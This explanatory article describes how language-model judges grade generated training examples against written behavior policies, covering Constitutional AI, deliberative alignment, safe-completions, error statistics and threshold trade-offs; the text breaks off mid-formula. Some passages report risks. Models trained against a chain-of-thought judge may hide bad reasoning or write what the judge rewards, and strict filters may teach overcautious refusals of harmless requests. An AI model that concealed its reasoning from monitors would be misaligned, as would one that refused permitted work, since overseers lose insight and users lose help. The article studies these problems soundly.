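# Language-model judges that grade generated training examples against written behavior policies

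## How a model comes to grade training examples against written rules

A company that builds an AI assistant usually writes rules for how the assistant should behave. It then trains a model to follow them, largely on examples, which are either conversations in which the assistant follows the rules or pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Language models now write a large share of these examples, and some of the examples they write break the rules. So developers give a language model the rules and an example, ask whether the example complies, and train on the ones that pass. The model that checks the examples is called the *judge* (some developers call it a grader), and an example it hasn't yet checked is a *candidate*.

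### What the written rules look like

The rules as a whole are the *policy*, and a single rule, with its exceptions and qualifiers, is a *clause*. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "policy" for the model under training, which is an unrelated sense of the word.)

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sorts the contents of the Model Spec, the company's behavior policy, into several kinds of text. Hard rules hold whatever a user or developer asks, so the assistant must refuse to help with a bomb. Defaults hold until someone asks for something else. For example, a user can generally get the assistant to roast them, despite a lower-ranking rule against abuse. Hints in the conversation can override some defaults, like tone, but only an explicit instruction can override others, like truthfulness. For gray areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to weigh and gives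 short examples, which usually set a compliant answer beside a violating one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer opens with ethical questions about tobacco, a violation that a judge would miss if it looked only for dangerous content.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have such clear-cut answers that they teach a reader little about difficult cases. That should worry anyone who gives the document to a judge, because a judge needs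 the examples for difficult cases.

Some policies are less rule-like. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and sets firm prohibitions only for some especially high-stakes behavior. A judge can check an answer against a prohibition fairly directly, but it first has to work out what an explanation implies for the case at hand, which presumably leaves more room for two judges to differ.

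### Why developers generate the examples

People use models as judges because they are much cheaper and faster than human judges. In *Lecture 7* of an online course on training language models, Lambert puts the cost of one preference judgment at $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, 100,000 judgments cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Lambert says the approach became workable only with models about as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones were not reliable enough to write or supervise training data.

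OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* points out that when a safety policy changes, existing human feedback may be out of date, and the company has to collect more. With a judge, developers can edit the policy text and rerun it on the examples.

Anthropic uses Claude for much of this work. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations where the constitution might be relevant, write responses that follow it, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on this data.

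Lambert cites a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data is noisier than synthetic preference data but less biased. Tired annotators make scattered mistakes that partly cancel out over thousands of examples. A model judge that misreads a clause is likely to misread it the same way every time, which puts a consistent error into the training data. Lambert adds that the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the switch to models is far from complete.

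### What a judge's prompt contains

A judge's prompt has four parts: the policy text, the conversation, a question, and a format for the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one of the simplest versions, a model that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. Developers send the policy with each request, so they can revise it without retraining the model.

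*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on synthetic data, includes a fuller template for scoring answers to harmful requests. The template contains Meta's acceptable use policy for the Llama 3 models, followed by a user's instruction and the response. The judge must summarize the user's intent and the response, then give a score from 1 to 5. A 1 is the ideal response to a policy-violating request, a 3 engages with the request and shows little grasp of the rules, and a 5 does everything the user wanted. The template introduces the instruction as one "that the model should not comply with", which leaves the judge to grade only the response, with no natural way to report that the request was acceptable.

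Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, add a fifth ingredient, a short rubric written for each conversation. Their judge evaluates finished models rather than filtering training data, but its prompt has the same basic structure, with the Model Spec, the conversation including the response, and the rubric. For example, if a developer allows a bot only one haiku per response and a user asks for three, one haiku complies under the rubric and anything else doesn't. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough on its own, but that in practice the rubric makes the grading more accurate. The judge returns a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. Guo and Wolfe sample five scores, take the median, and count 6 or 7 as compliant. In a filter, 6 would be the *acceptance threshold*, the minimum score a candidate needs for developers to keep it.

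Other prompts show the judge two responses and ask which is better. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert reproduces a prompt that asks for an explanation and then a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

### Four training terms

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, which makes it more likely to produce those answers. Anthropic does this with answers that show how the constitution applies to difficult questions.

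**Preference training** uses two answers to the same prompt, one labeled as better, to teach the model to favor answers like that one over answers like the other.

A **reward model** takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating the answer. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* that developers typically train it on labeled pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which depends only on the difference between the scores.

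In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version.

Whichever method the developers choose, the model that learns from the judge's output is the *student model*.

### Four uses for a verdict

The simplest use of a judge is to discard candidate examples. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a paper on what an AI agent should authorize its helper agents to do, used a judge to check generated records of agents at work. The judge kept 2,871 records, about 65%, and rejected another 1,542 in which it found at least one error. It checked for quite different kinds of error, recording 895 failures for incorrect or incomplete work and 129 for touching a protected file.

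Developers can also rank candidates. In *rejection sampling*, they generate several answers to each prompt (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more), score them all, and fine-tune on the best. If developers keep the top answer for every prompt, they keep a rule-breaking answer whenever all the answers to a prompt break the rules. If they instead keep the highest-scoring answers overall, hard prompts can drop out. In Lambert's example with five prompts, one prompt ends up with two answers in the training set and another with none.

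A judge can label pairs of responses for preference training by choosing which response follows the policy better. Each choice is called an *AI preference label*. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, made this use well known. Early versions chose the response whose letter, A or B, the judge gave the higher probability, while newer ones let the judge reason before it picks.

Finally, the judge's score can serve as the *reward* in reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a reward model with access to the safety policy first filters the fine-tuning data and later supplies the reward. The judge's errors seem more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in filtering. A filter can only let through mistakes that the generating model happened to make, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model being trained for whatever the judge overrates, so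 that model tends to produce more of it. Lambert lists some familiar results, such as answers that grow longer because longer answers score higher.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A policy contains this clause:

> Do not recommend a dose of a prescription medicine, except to repeat what the user says their doctor prescribed.

The part after "except" is a *carve-out*, which permits something the clause would otherwise forbid. A user writes that their doctor prescribed 20 mg of a blood-pressure medicine once a day, that their readings are still high, and that they can't remember how much to take. A model generates three responses.

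| Response | What it does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends going up to 40 mg | Violates |
| B | Repeats the prescribed 20 mg once a day | Complies |
| C | Refuses to repeat any dose | Complies with this clause |

Suppose the judge passes A because the user mentioned a doctor and the judge reads the exception as covering any dose of that medicine. This is a *false accept*, which lets a violating example into the training data. If the judge discards B because it sees a number of milligrams and overlooks the exception, that is a *false reject*, and a compliant example is lost.

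Response C complies with this clause, because the carve-out *permits* the assistant to repeat the dose but doesn't require it to. C is still no use to the user, and a separate clause on helpfulness might well rule it out. If a judge keeps C and its only error is discarding B, every example it keeps complies with the clause, but the student sees refusals and no repeated doses. When a judge compares pairs, the clause settles whether A or B is better, but not whether B or C is, so a judge that has to choose between B and C must base its preference on something else.

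### Counting the errors

To count errors, developers need an answer key. A *gold set* is a collection of examples that the policy's authors or trained experts have labeled. Suppose a gold set has 100 candidates, and a judge sorts them like this:

| | Judge keeps | Judge discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 72 | 8 (false rejects) | 80 |
| Violates | 3 (false accepts) | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

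*Precision* is the share of kept examples that really comply, here 72 of 75, or 96%. *Recall* is the share of compliant examples that the judge keeps, here 72 of 80, or 90%. False accepts lower precision and false rejects lower recall, so developers track precision if they worry about bad training data and recall if they worry about losing good data.

The judge also agrees with the gold labels on 72 + 17 = 89 of the 100. That number flatters it. A judge that passed everything without reading it would agree on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each one says yes:

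κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge keeps 75% of the examples and 80% of the gold set is compliant, so by chance both would mark an example compliant 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time and noncompliant 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, even though it agrees with the gold labels 80% of the time.

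The same correction helps in interpreting a published agreement rate. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared its judge, GLM-5.2, with a second model, GPT-6 Sol, on 100 candidates drawn before filtering, and the two agreed on 91%. If we assume, based on the share of candidates that survived overall, that each model passes about 65%, chance agreement is 54.5% and kappa is about 0.80, which is good agreement. But both raters are models, and they could share a misreading that a person who knows what the rules were meant to say might catch.

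### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence can settle different questions about these judges. Developers' reports can establish that a company uses a judge at a certain step and how it set the judge up, but they can't by themselves show that the verdicts were right. Calculations from error rates like those in the table can show what the surviving data must contain, but they are only as accurate as those rates.

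Experiments on judges hold the example fixed and change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as which response comes first. If a pass turns into a fail (a *flip*), the experimenter knows without a gold set that at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. A flip doesn't show which one, though, and a judge that never flips may be wrong every time. Measuring correctness requires comparing verdicts with human labels, and this works only to the extent that the labelers read the policy as its authors did.

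None of this shows how judging errors affect the trained assistant. A student model might be unaffected by a few hundred false accepts, or it might learn a bad behavior from a handful. Finding out requires training students on data with different judging errors and comparing how they behave. These experiments cost the most to run, and a result for one student model and one policy may not apply to others.

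## What developers report about their own filtering pipelines

Several developers have described their pipelines in enough detail to trace an example from the first prompt to the training set. The pipelines differ mainly in how much the judge is shown and what happens to an example after it is graded.

### From Sparrow to Constitutional AI

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, is an early case in which a model graded a chatbot's conversations against written rules. DeepMind wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. It gave people one rule at a time and asked them to try to make Sparrow break it, then record whether it did. DeepMind then trained a model on those judgments to estimate the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a given dialogue. The model takes the rule's text as input, so one model could cover all the rules. DeepMind used the estimates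 to choose among candidate replies and as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

Sparrow's judge learned what each rule meant from human verdicts, so if the raters misunderstood a rule, the judge probably did too. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human verdicts on harmlessness with those of a language model that applied a short list of principles directly. They wanted to avoid relabeling whenever the rules changed. They were also dissatisfied with their earlier labels, because their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant could get stuck dodging questions for the rest of a conversation.

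The first stage of their pipeline has no judge. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke harmful behavior. The model then critiques its answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model writes that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and it then revises the answer to decline the request. The model repeats the process with other randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tune on the final revisions, including any that still break a principle.

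*Constitutional AI* uses the judge in its second stage. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and two responses marked A and B. The pipeline takes the probabilities the judge gives to A and B, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the result as the training label, so close judgments affect training less than confident ones. For example, if the judge gives A a probability of 0.72 and B a probability of 0.18, the label is 80% for A and 20% for B.

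These labels train a *preference model*, also called a reward model. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness and mixed in human labels for helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, the preference model, rather than the judge, scored the student's answers, and those scores served as the reward.

The judge gets only one principle in each comparison. That works well enough when every principle makes sense alone. But if a policy states a rule in one place and its exception in another, a judge given only the rule would apply it without the exception.

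Bai and colleagues did test whether models could make such judgments. They used 438 pairs of responses in which the researchers had chosen the better answer themselves. Models already scored well over 90% on the older 221 pairs, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, including some in which an evasive answer should lose to a harmless and helpful one. Letting larger models reason before answering improved their accuracy considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it a little more. The best results approached those of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The pairs work much like a gold set, which most later reports lack. But they test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in general, so a good score doesn't establish that the judge interpreted any particular one of the 16 principles correctly.

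### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the student learns from labels and never sees the principles behind them in training. OpenAI designed deliberative alignment, which it announced in December 2024, to teach the student the policy text itself. The pipeline OpenAI describes runs as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought*, a passage of working, before it answers.
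2. OpenAI takes prompts that carry a safety category and puts the policy text for that category into the system prompt. The model then produces a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy scores the results, and OpenAI filters the dataset on those scores.
4. OpenAI fine-tunes the student on the surviving prompts, chains of thought and answers, with the policy text removed from the prompts. The student has to learn to recall the relevant rules without being shown them.
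5. In reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers, and the same reward model scores them, again with access to the policy.

OpenAI illustrates the trained model's behavior with a request, written in a simple letter-substitution code, for an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, notes that running such a site may be legal, concludes that the user is asking how to hide from the police, and refuses. If a training example looked like this, the judge at step 3 would have to check the chain of thought as well as the refusal. The refusal might be right while the chain of thought misstated the policy, and a student model trained on that example would learn the misstatement too.

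The safety category assigned to a request also matters, because it determines which part of the policy the generating model is given. A request for an ex-partner's address, for example, could be labeled as privacy or violence. If the label is wrong, the judge presumably gets the same wrong part of the policy as the generating model, so it can't detect when an answer breaks a clause that was left out.

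Using one reward model for both steps has a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning could in principle correct bad habits that the filter missed, but it won't correct a habit that came from the judge misreading a clause if the judge still misreads it the same way. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz objects more broadly that the process can entrench and enlarge an early mistake, because the model judges its own outputs inside the training loop and humans check the results only afterwards.

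That argument is about what could happen, and OpenAI's published results were good. Its o1 model did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing requests that used tricks to get around its rules, without refusing more harmless ones. Mowshowitz agreed that the method worked well for this purpose. External benchmarks like these would probably expose a judge that was badly wrong about refusals in general, but they are much less likely to expose one that misreads a single exception, because few test prompts would depend on that exception.

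OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the acceptance threshold, the number of discarded examples, or the rule for combining scores if the judge gives more than one.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline with open models. As in the original, the generating models received policy text for each category. Llama-3-Guard-8B, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta, served as the judge, filtering the data and supplying the reward. The researchers tried 7 generating models and 6 students, and the students still gave unsafe answers after training. Internally, those answers looked more like the output of the original model, before safety training, than the safe answers did. When the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt, the students answered safely more than half the time on a significant fraction of the prompts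 that had first produced an unsafe answer. An unsafe answer from a student is therefore weak evidence that the judge let a bad example through, because the student may have retained the behavior from the original model.

### Whether the judge should see the reasoning

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI gives the judge the chain of thought when filtering fine-tuning data, but only the prompt and final answer during reinforcement learning. The worry is that a model penalized for bad reasoning during training may learn to keep it out of the chain of thought and go on behaving badly.

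The drawback is that the judge can't determine how the student reached its answer. If the student refuses a request because of a rule it invented, and a real rule happens to forbid the same thing, the answer earns full reward, which also rewards following the invented rule.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses a judge that rewards both the chain of thought and the answer. The paper reports that reasoning models separate safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in their intermediate reasoning, and argues that rewarding only the answer may leave this gap in place. Half of the training examples begin with reasoning that pushes the model the wrong way, so that it has to recover. OpenAI's worry applies to this design, because a better score for the reasoning could mean that the model reasons more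 safely or that it has learned to write what the judge scores highly, and the judge's scores alone can't distinguish the two.

### Scoring safety and helpfulness together

OpenAI used deliberative alignment for o3 and o4-mini, according to their system card (a developer's report on a model's training and safety tests). For GPT-5, OpenAI stopped training the model to either help fully or refuse outright, and instead used a method called *safe-completions*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the judging in more detail than the earlier announcement did.

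The fine-tuning stage is much the same. A judge with access to the category's policy filters out examples with unsafe answers. But the generating model can now answer fully, give only general guidance that stays within the policy, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between are for borderline or minor violations. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

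r = h × s

A definite violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. (In OpenAI's earlier Rule-Based Rewards, OpenAI also combined scores for following rules with a separate reward for helpfulness.)

The blood-pressure example from the previous section, with invented scores, shows how this handles a useless but compliant answer. Response A recommends a higher dose, so with s = 0 its reward is 0. Response B repeats the prescribed 20 mg and earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Response C refuses to repeat any dose and earns 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. B now scores higher than C, a ranking the clause alone couldn't settle. But if the safety judge fails to apply the carve-out and gives B an s of 0.2, B earns only 0.18 even though its helpfulness score is correct, and training pushes the student toward the refusal.

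OpenAI also changed what the judge has to decide. Under the older rules on wrongdoing, the main question was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for it. Yuan and colleagues replaced that with whether the answer would *materially* lower the barrier to harm. The new rules allow a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not specific, actionable help. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, the assistant should refuse to give even general information. Degree of harm seems harder to judge consistently than what the user asked for, but the paper gives no error rate for the training judge under either version of the rules.

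The paper's large human evaluation compared models and did not directly test the judge. Three to five reviewers compared answers from pairs of models on each of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe, against 85% of o3's, and also found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful. OpenAI's automated graders likewise put GPT-5 Thinking ahead on both counts. This agreement supports the claim that the new model was better, but it is only weak evidence about the graders' individual verdicts, because two graders can disagree about many particular answers and still rank two models in the same order.

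Yuan and colleagues also deliberately withheld OpenAI's policy from the reviewers, to get a view of safety that was independent of the company's rules. So when a reviewer and a judge disagree about an answer, the judge may have misread the policy, or the policy may differ from the reviewer's opinion, and nobody can count the judge's errors from the comparison. Yuan and colleagues come closest to admitting error when they discuss a separate model that sorted the test prompts by intent. They write that it leaned conservative and marked some arguably ambiguous prompts as malicious, but they don't say how many.

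### Anthropic's use of its constitution

Anthropic still has Claude write and rank training data under its constitution. The company's January 2026 account of the new constitution includes no counts of ranked or rejected responses or accuracy figures.

It also leaves open how much of the constitution Claude sees when it ranks. The old method of drawing one principle from a list is hard to apply to a document that mostly explains its reasons, since a single passage may make little sense without the others. Yuan and colleagues cite the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic reported preferring responses that both complied with its policy and were more helpful. This resembles multiplying the two scores, although Anthropic didn't describe a formula.

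### A dataset with published counts

*From Procedures to Permissions*, the November 2026 paper on what an AI agent should let its helper agents do, discloses much more about its filter. The pipeline starts from *Skills*, which are packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of work. The model GLM-5.2 uses each Skill to write a task and a step-by-step procedure that lists the tools and files each step needs. A main agent carries out the task, hands some steps to helpers, and specifies which tools and files the helper may use for each of those steps.

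The judge, also GLM-5.2, then receives the Skill, the task, the permissions, the full record of the work and the finished product, but not the procedure. It checks whether the agent completed the task correctly, respected the permissions, actually used the Skill, and worked in a natural way. A record must pass all of these checks to enter the training set. Under this rule, the judge rejected 1,542 of the 4,413 records.

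The paper also counts the failures by type. Besides incorrect work and protected-file violations, the judge found 431 records that didn't really use the Skill and 385 that seemed unnatural. The four types add up to 1,840 failures, 298 more than the number of rejected records. At most 298 records can therefore have failed for more than one reason, so at least 1,244 of the rejected records, or about 81%, failed for only one, and a single mistaken finding could have caused a good example among them to be rejected.

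None of the four failure types covers overly broad permissions, although the dataset is meant to teach narrow ones. The judge checks whether a helper stayed within its permissions, but a helper could hardly exceed them if the main agent had given it the entire workspace. The pipeline relies on the procedure to keep permissions narrow, and the judge isn't given that procedure.

This seems to have worked reasonably well. After training on the data, one student's precision in granting access to files rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, so a good share of the permissions in the records must have been narrow enough to learn from. Students also did worse when the researchers replaced the judge's selection with a random one, so the judge's verdicts carried some information about which records were worth keeping. The verdicts don't show how many of the 2,871 kept records contain errors.

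### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

GLM-5.2 both generated the records and judged them, although the paper calls the judge independent. An error in how GLM-5.2 interpreted a Skill during generation could easily recur during judging. Comparing its verdicts with those of GPT-6 Sol was a sensible precaution, and the two models' verdicts matched on 91 of 100 records.

The two judges disagreed on nine of the 100 sampled records. One of them must have been wrong each time, so together they made at least nine errors in 200 verdicts. If the same rate held for all 4,413 records, replacing one judge with the other would change about 400 verdicts. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%.

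Both judges could be wrong about any number of the 91 records they agreed on. Suppose the rules forbid a helper from opening a protected file, but both models assume it may open the file as long as it changes nothing. Both would pass every record with that violation, and each one would count as an agreement. Shared mistakes like this are quite likely when two models have learned from similar text. They are even more likely when both models receive the same prompt, as they did here, because a vague criterion can mislead both in the same way.

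*From Procedures to Permissions* accurately describes the comparison as a measure of how much the verdicts depend on the choice of judge. It then concludes that the agreement supports using a model as the filter, but that conclusion requires a gold set, which the comparison didn't include.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons judges gave with those people gave. They found that judges can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons and that measuring accuracy alone doesn't reveal which judges do this. In the blood-pressure example, a judge might correctly reject response A, but only because it mentions a number of milligrams. The same reasoning would make the judge reject response B, which the policy allows. Two judges that both reasoned this way would agree on both responses and be wrong about one.

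### What the reports leave out

The pipelines differ a good deal in what their developers disclosed:

| Pipeline | How a verdict is applied | Count of discards | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The judge's probabilities become preference labels | No discard step | 438 pairs with answers chosen by the researchers |
| Deliberative alignment, as announced | Filter with no stated threshold, then reward | None given | Benchmarks of the finished model |
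| Safe-completions | Filter with no stated threshold, then helpfulness × safety | None given | Human comparison of finished models, without the policy |
| *From Procedures to Permissions* | A record must pass every check | 1,542 of 4,413 | Agreement with a second model on 100 records |

None of these four gives the judge's error rate for each clause. An overall rate can hide a clause that the judge grades badly. If one clause decides 10% of the examples, and the judge is right only half the time on those, no better than chance, but always right on the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 95%, but the student would get almost no useful guidance about that clause.

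Outsiders usually can't work out the missing rates because they lack the policy text that the judge used. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but Yuan and colleagues refer to an internal content policy that they didn't show their reviewers. *STAR-1* (2025), an open safety dataset, had to supply its own policies for each category because earlier work on deliberative alignment hadn't provided concrete ones.

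The missing thresholds and discard counts would give some idea of how strict a filter was. But a filter may discard very little either because its judge is lenient or because the generating model produced few bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang found, for example, that larger generating models produced fewer harmful responses to the same prompts.

The discarded examples would be more useful than the counts. A reader who has only the surviving data can look for examples the judge wrongly accepted, but not for those it wrongly rejected, because they are missing from the data. *From Procedures to Permissions* at least prints some of its failure cases in an appendix. A developer could go further by having the people who wrote the policy label a few hundred randomly chosen discards, which would be enough to estimate roughly how many good examples the judge had rejected.

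## What a filter's error rates imply for the data it keeps

Developers rarely publish their judges' error rates, but calculations with assumed rates show how much the quality of the kept data depends on the candidate examples and on which ones the judge misgrades.

### How many violations survive

Let p be the share of candidates that violate the policy. Let m be the *miss rate*, the share of violating candidates that the judge passes, and let r be the *false-reject rate*, the share of compliant candidates that it discards. Out of all the candidates, the judge keeps a fraction pm that violate and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) that comply. The share of violations among the kept examples is therefore

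pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidates, of which 20% violate the policy (p = 0.2), and the judge passes 10% of the violating candidates (m = 0.1) and rejects 5% of the compliant ones (r = 0.05). The judge then passes 20 of the 200 violating candidates and 760 of the 800 compliant ones. Of the resulting 780 training examples, 20, or 2.6%, violate the policy.

The share of kept examples that break the policy depends heavily on the generating model. With the same judge, it would be 0.2% if 2% of the candidates broke the policy and 9.5% if half of them did. A developer who writes a new batch of prompts aimed at difficult clauses will probably raise p, the fraction of candidates that break the policy, and then the old figure no longer applies, even though the judge hasn't changed.

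These error rates are invented, and some judges do much worse. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models each checked feedback that all 14 had written on 366 buggy student programs. The models recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A policy judge with similar error rates (m = 0.75 and r = 0.04) would reduce the share of violations only from 20% to about 16%.

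False rejects also raise the share of violations, because they remove compliant examples and leave the same violations in a smaller dataset. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports that small safety judges, compared with human labels on 194 responses, wrongly flagged 24% to 50% of the safe ones. With r = 0.5 in the example above, the judge would keep only 400 compliant examples and the same 20 violations, raising the violations' share to 4.8%. The judges' main mistake was to flag responses that acknowledged a risk but declined to give harmful advice. A filter that made the same mistake would remove these careful answers much more often than other kinds.

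### When the misses fall on one clause

The formula treats misses as if they were scattered over the whole policy. A judge that misreads a clause concentrates them.

The dose clause from the earlier example has an exception that lets the assistant repeat the dose the user's doctor prescribed. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidates depend on that exception. Of these, 25 recommend a new dose, which violates the clause, and 25 repeat the prescribed one. The judge wrongly applies the exception to any dose of the prescribed medicine, so it passes 20 of the 25 violating answers. It misses no other violations.

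| Candidates | Violating, kept | Compliant, kept | Violations among kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose carve-out | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 45% |
| Everything else | 0 of 175 | 736 of 775 | 0% |
| All | 20 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 2.6% |

The overall figure is still 2.6%, but on this clause the student trains on 24 examples of the right behavior and 20 of the wrong one.

A random spot check would probably not reveal the problem. In a sample of 100 kept examples, five or six on average would concern the carve-out, and two or three of those would be wrong. A reviewer could easily take them for random errors. If the reviewer instead drew 20 kept examples for each clause, about nine of the 20 for the carve-out would be wrong, which is hard to overlook.

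### What a stricter threshold removes

An obvious way to reduce false accepts is to raise the acceptance threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 800 compliant candidates are borderline, meaning they come close to breaking a rule without doing so. An answer that repeats a prescribed dose is one example.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, kept (of 200) | 20 | 5 |
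| Clearly compliant, kept (of 700) | 690 | 665 |
| Borderline compliant, kept (of 100) | 70 | 15 |
| Violations among kept | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The higher threshold removes three-quarters of the surviving violations and few of the clearly compliant examples. It also removes most of the borderline examples, which show a student model how much the policy allows. The remaining examples are mostly help with plainly harmless requests and refusals of anything that resembles a forbidden one, which can teach the student to be overcautious. A developer who tracks only the share of violations will see the improvement but miss this effect.

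*STAR-1*, the open safety dataset, used about as strict a threshold as possible. Its researchers began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, and removing duplicates left 40,961. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each instruction, with the policy for its category included in the prompt. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning and answer from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether they were safe, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was coherent and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, scored 10 on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

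A filter this strict must have discarded many good candidates, unless nearly all the candidates were bad. If half of the 40,961 actually met all three criteria, GPT-4o rejected at least 88% of those. Discarding most candidates also doesn't guarantee clean data. If half of all candidates violate a policy and a judge discards 90% of the compliant ones, it must also discard 99.8% of the violating ones to reduce violations to 2% of the data it keeps.

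The scores did carry useful information. Two student models gave safe answers about 12 percentage points more often, on average, when trained on 1,000 high-scoring examples than when trained on 1,000 medium-scoring ones. The scores also covered relevance and reasoning, so this difference doesn't show how many violations the cutoff removed.

The *STAR-1* students also refused some harmless requests that looked harmful. After the researchers added 915 harmless requests of this kind to the training data, two students handled 78.1% of such requests without overrefusing, up from 68.9%, but their average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The strict cutoff may have contributed to the overcaution, but the original dataset contained only harmful instructions, which would probably teach refusal at any cutoff.

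### One threshold, several thresholds, or human review

Using a single threshold for the whole policy is simplest, but it assumes that the judge is about equally strict on every clause. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) give evidence against this assumption in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*. They work on MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools with 21 automated evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure. Before they adjusted the evaluators, the same judge model flagged 54.7% of 2,482 test cases as shallow and 0.3% as sycophantic. Nearly all the flags across the 21 evaluators were false, so the false-alarm rates differed too much for a single threshold to suit every rule.

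Setting a threshold for each clause solves this, but it requires a gold set for each clause. Small gold sets give imprecise estimates of error rates. MagicSchool's smallest set of severe failures had 12 cases, and the evaluator caught all 12, but the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate extends down to 73.5%. With 79 cases and no misses, the lower limit is 95.4%.

If the judge gives a score and not just a yes or no, a developer can also accept high-scoring examples, reject low-scoring ones, and send the middle band to human reviewers. If 10% of 100,000 candidates fall in that band, the review costs $10,000 to $100,000 at Lambert's figure of $1 to $10 per human judgment. Review is most useful for keeping borderline compliant examples, because a person can accept them without letting the violations through.

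Neither approach helps much when the judge misreads a carve-out. In the dose example, the judge scores the violating answers well above the middle band, so no one reviews them. Raising the threshold for that clause would remove the compliant answers too, because the judge gives both similar scores. To fix the problem, someone has to label some examples that the clause covers, notice the pattern of errors, and rewrite the clause or the judge's prompt.

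### Picking the best of several candidates

Rejection sampling that keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers favors answers with upward scoring errors. If each score is true quality plus error, s = q + e, the highest-scoring answer probably has both high quality and an upward error, because each raises the score.

If q and e are independent and normally distributed, the share of the winner's advantage that reflects true quality is, on average,

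var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

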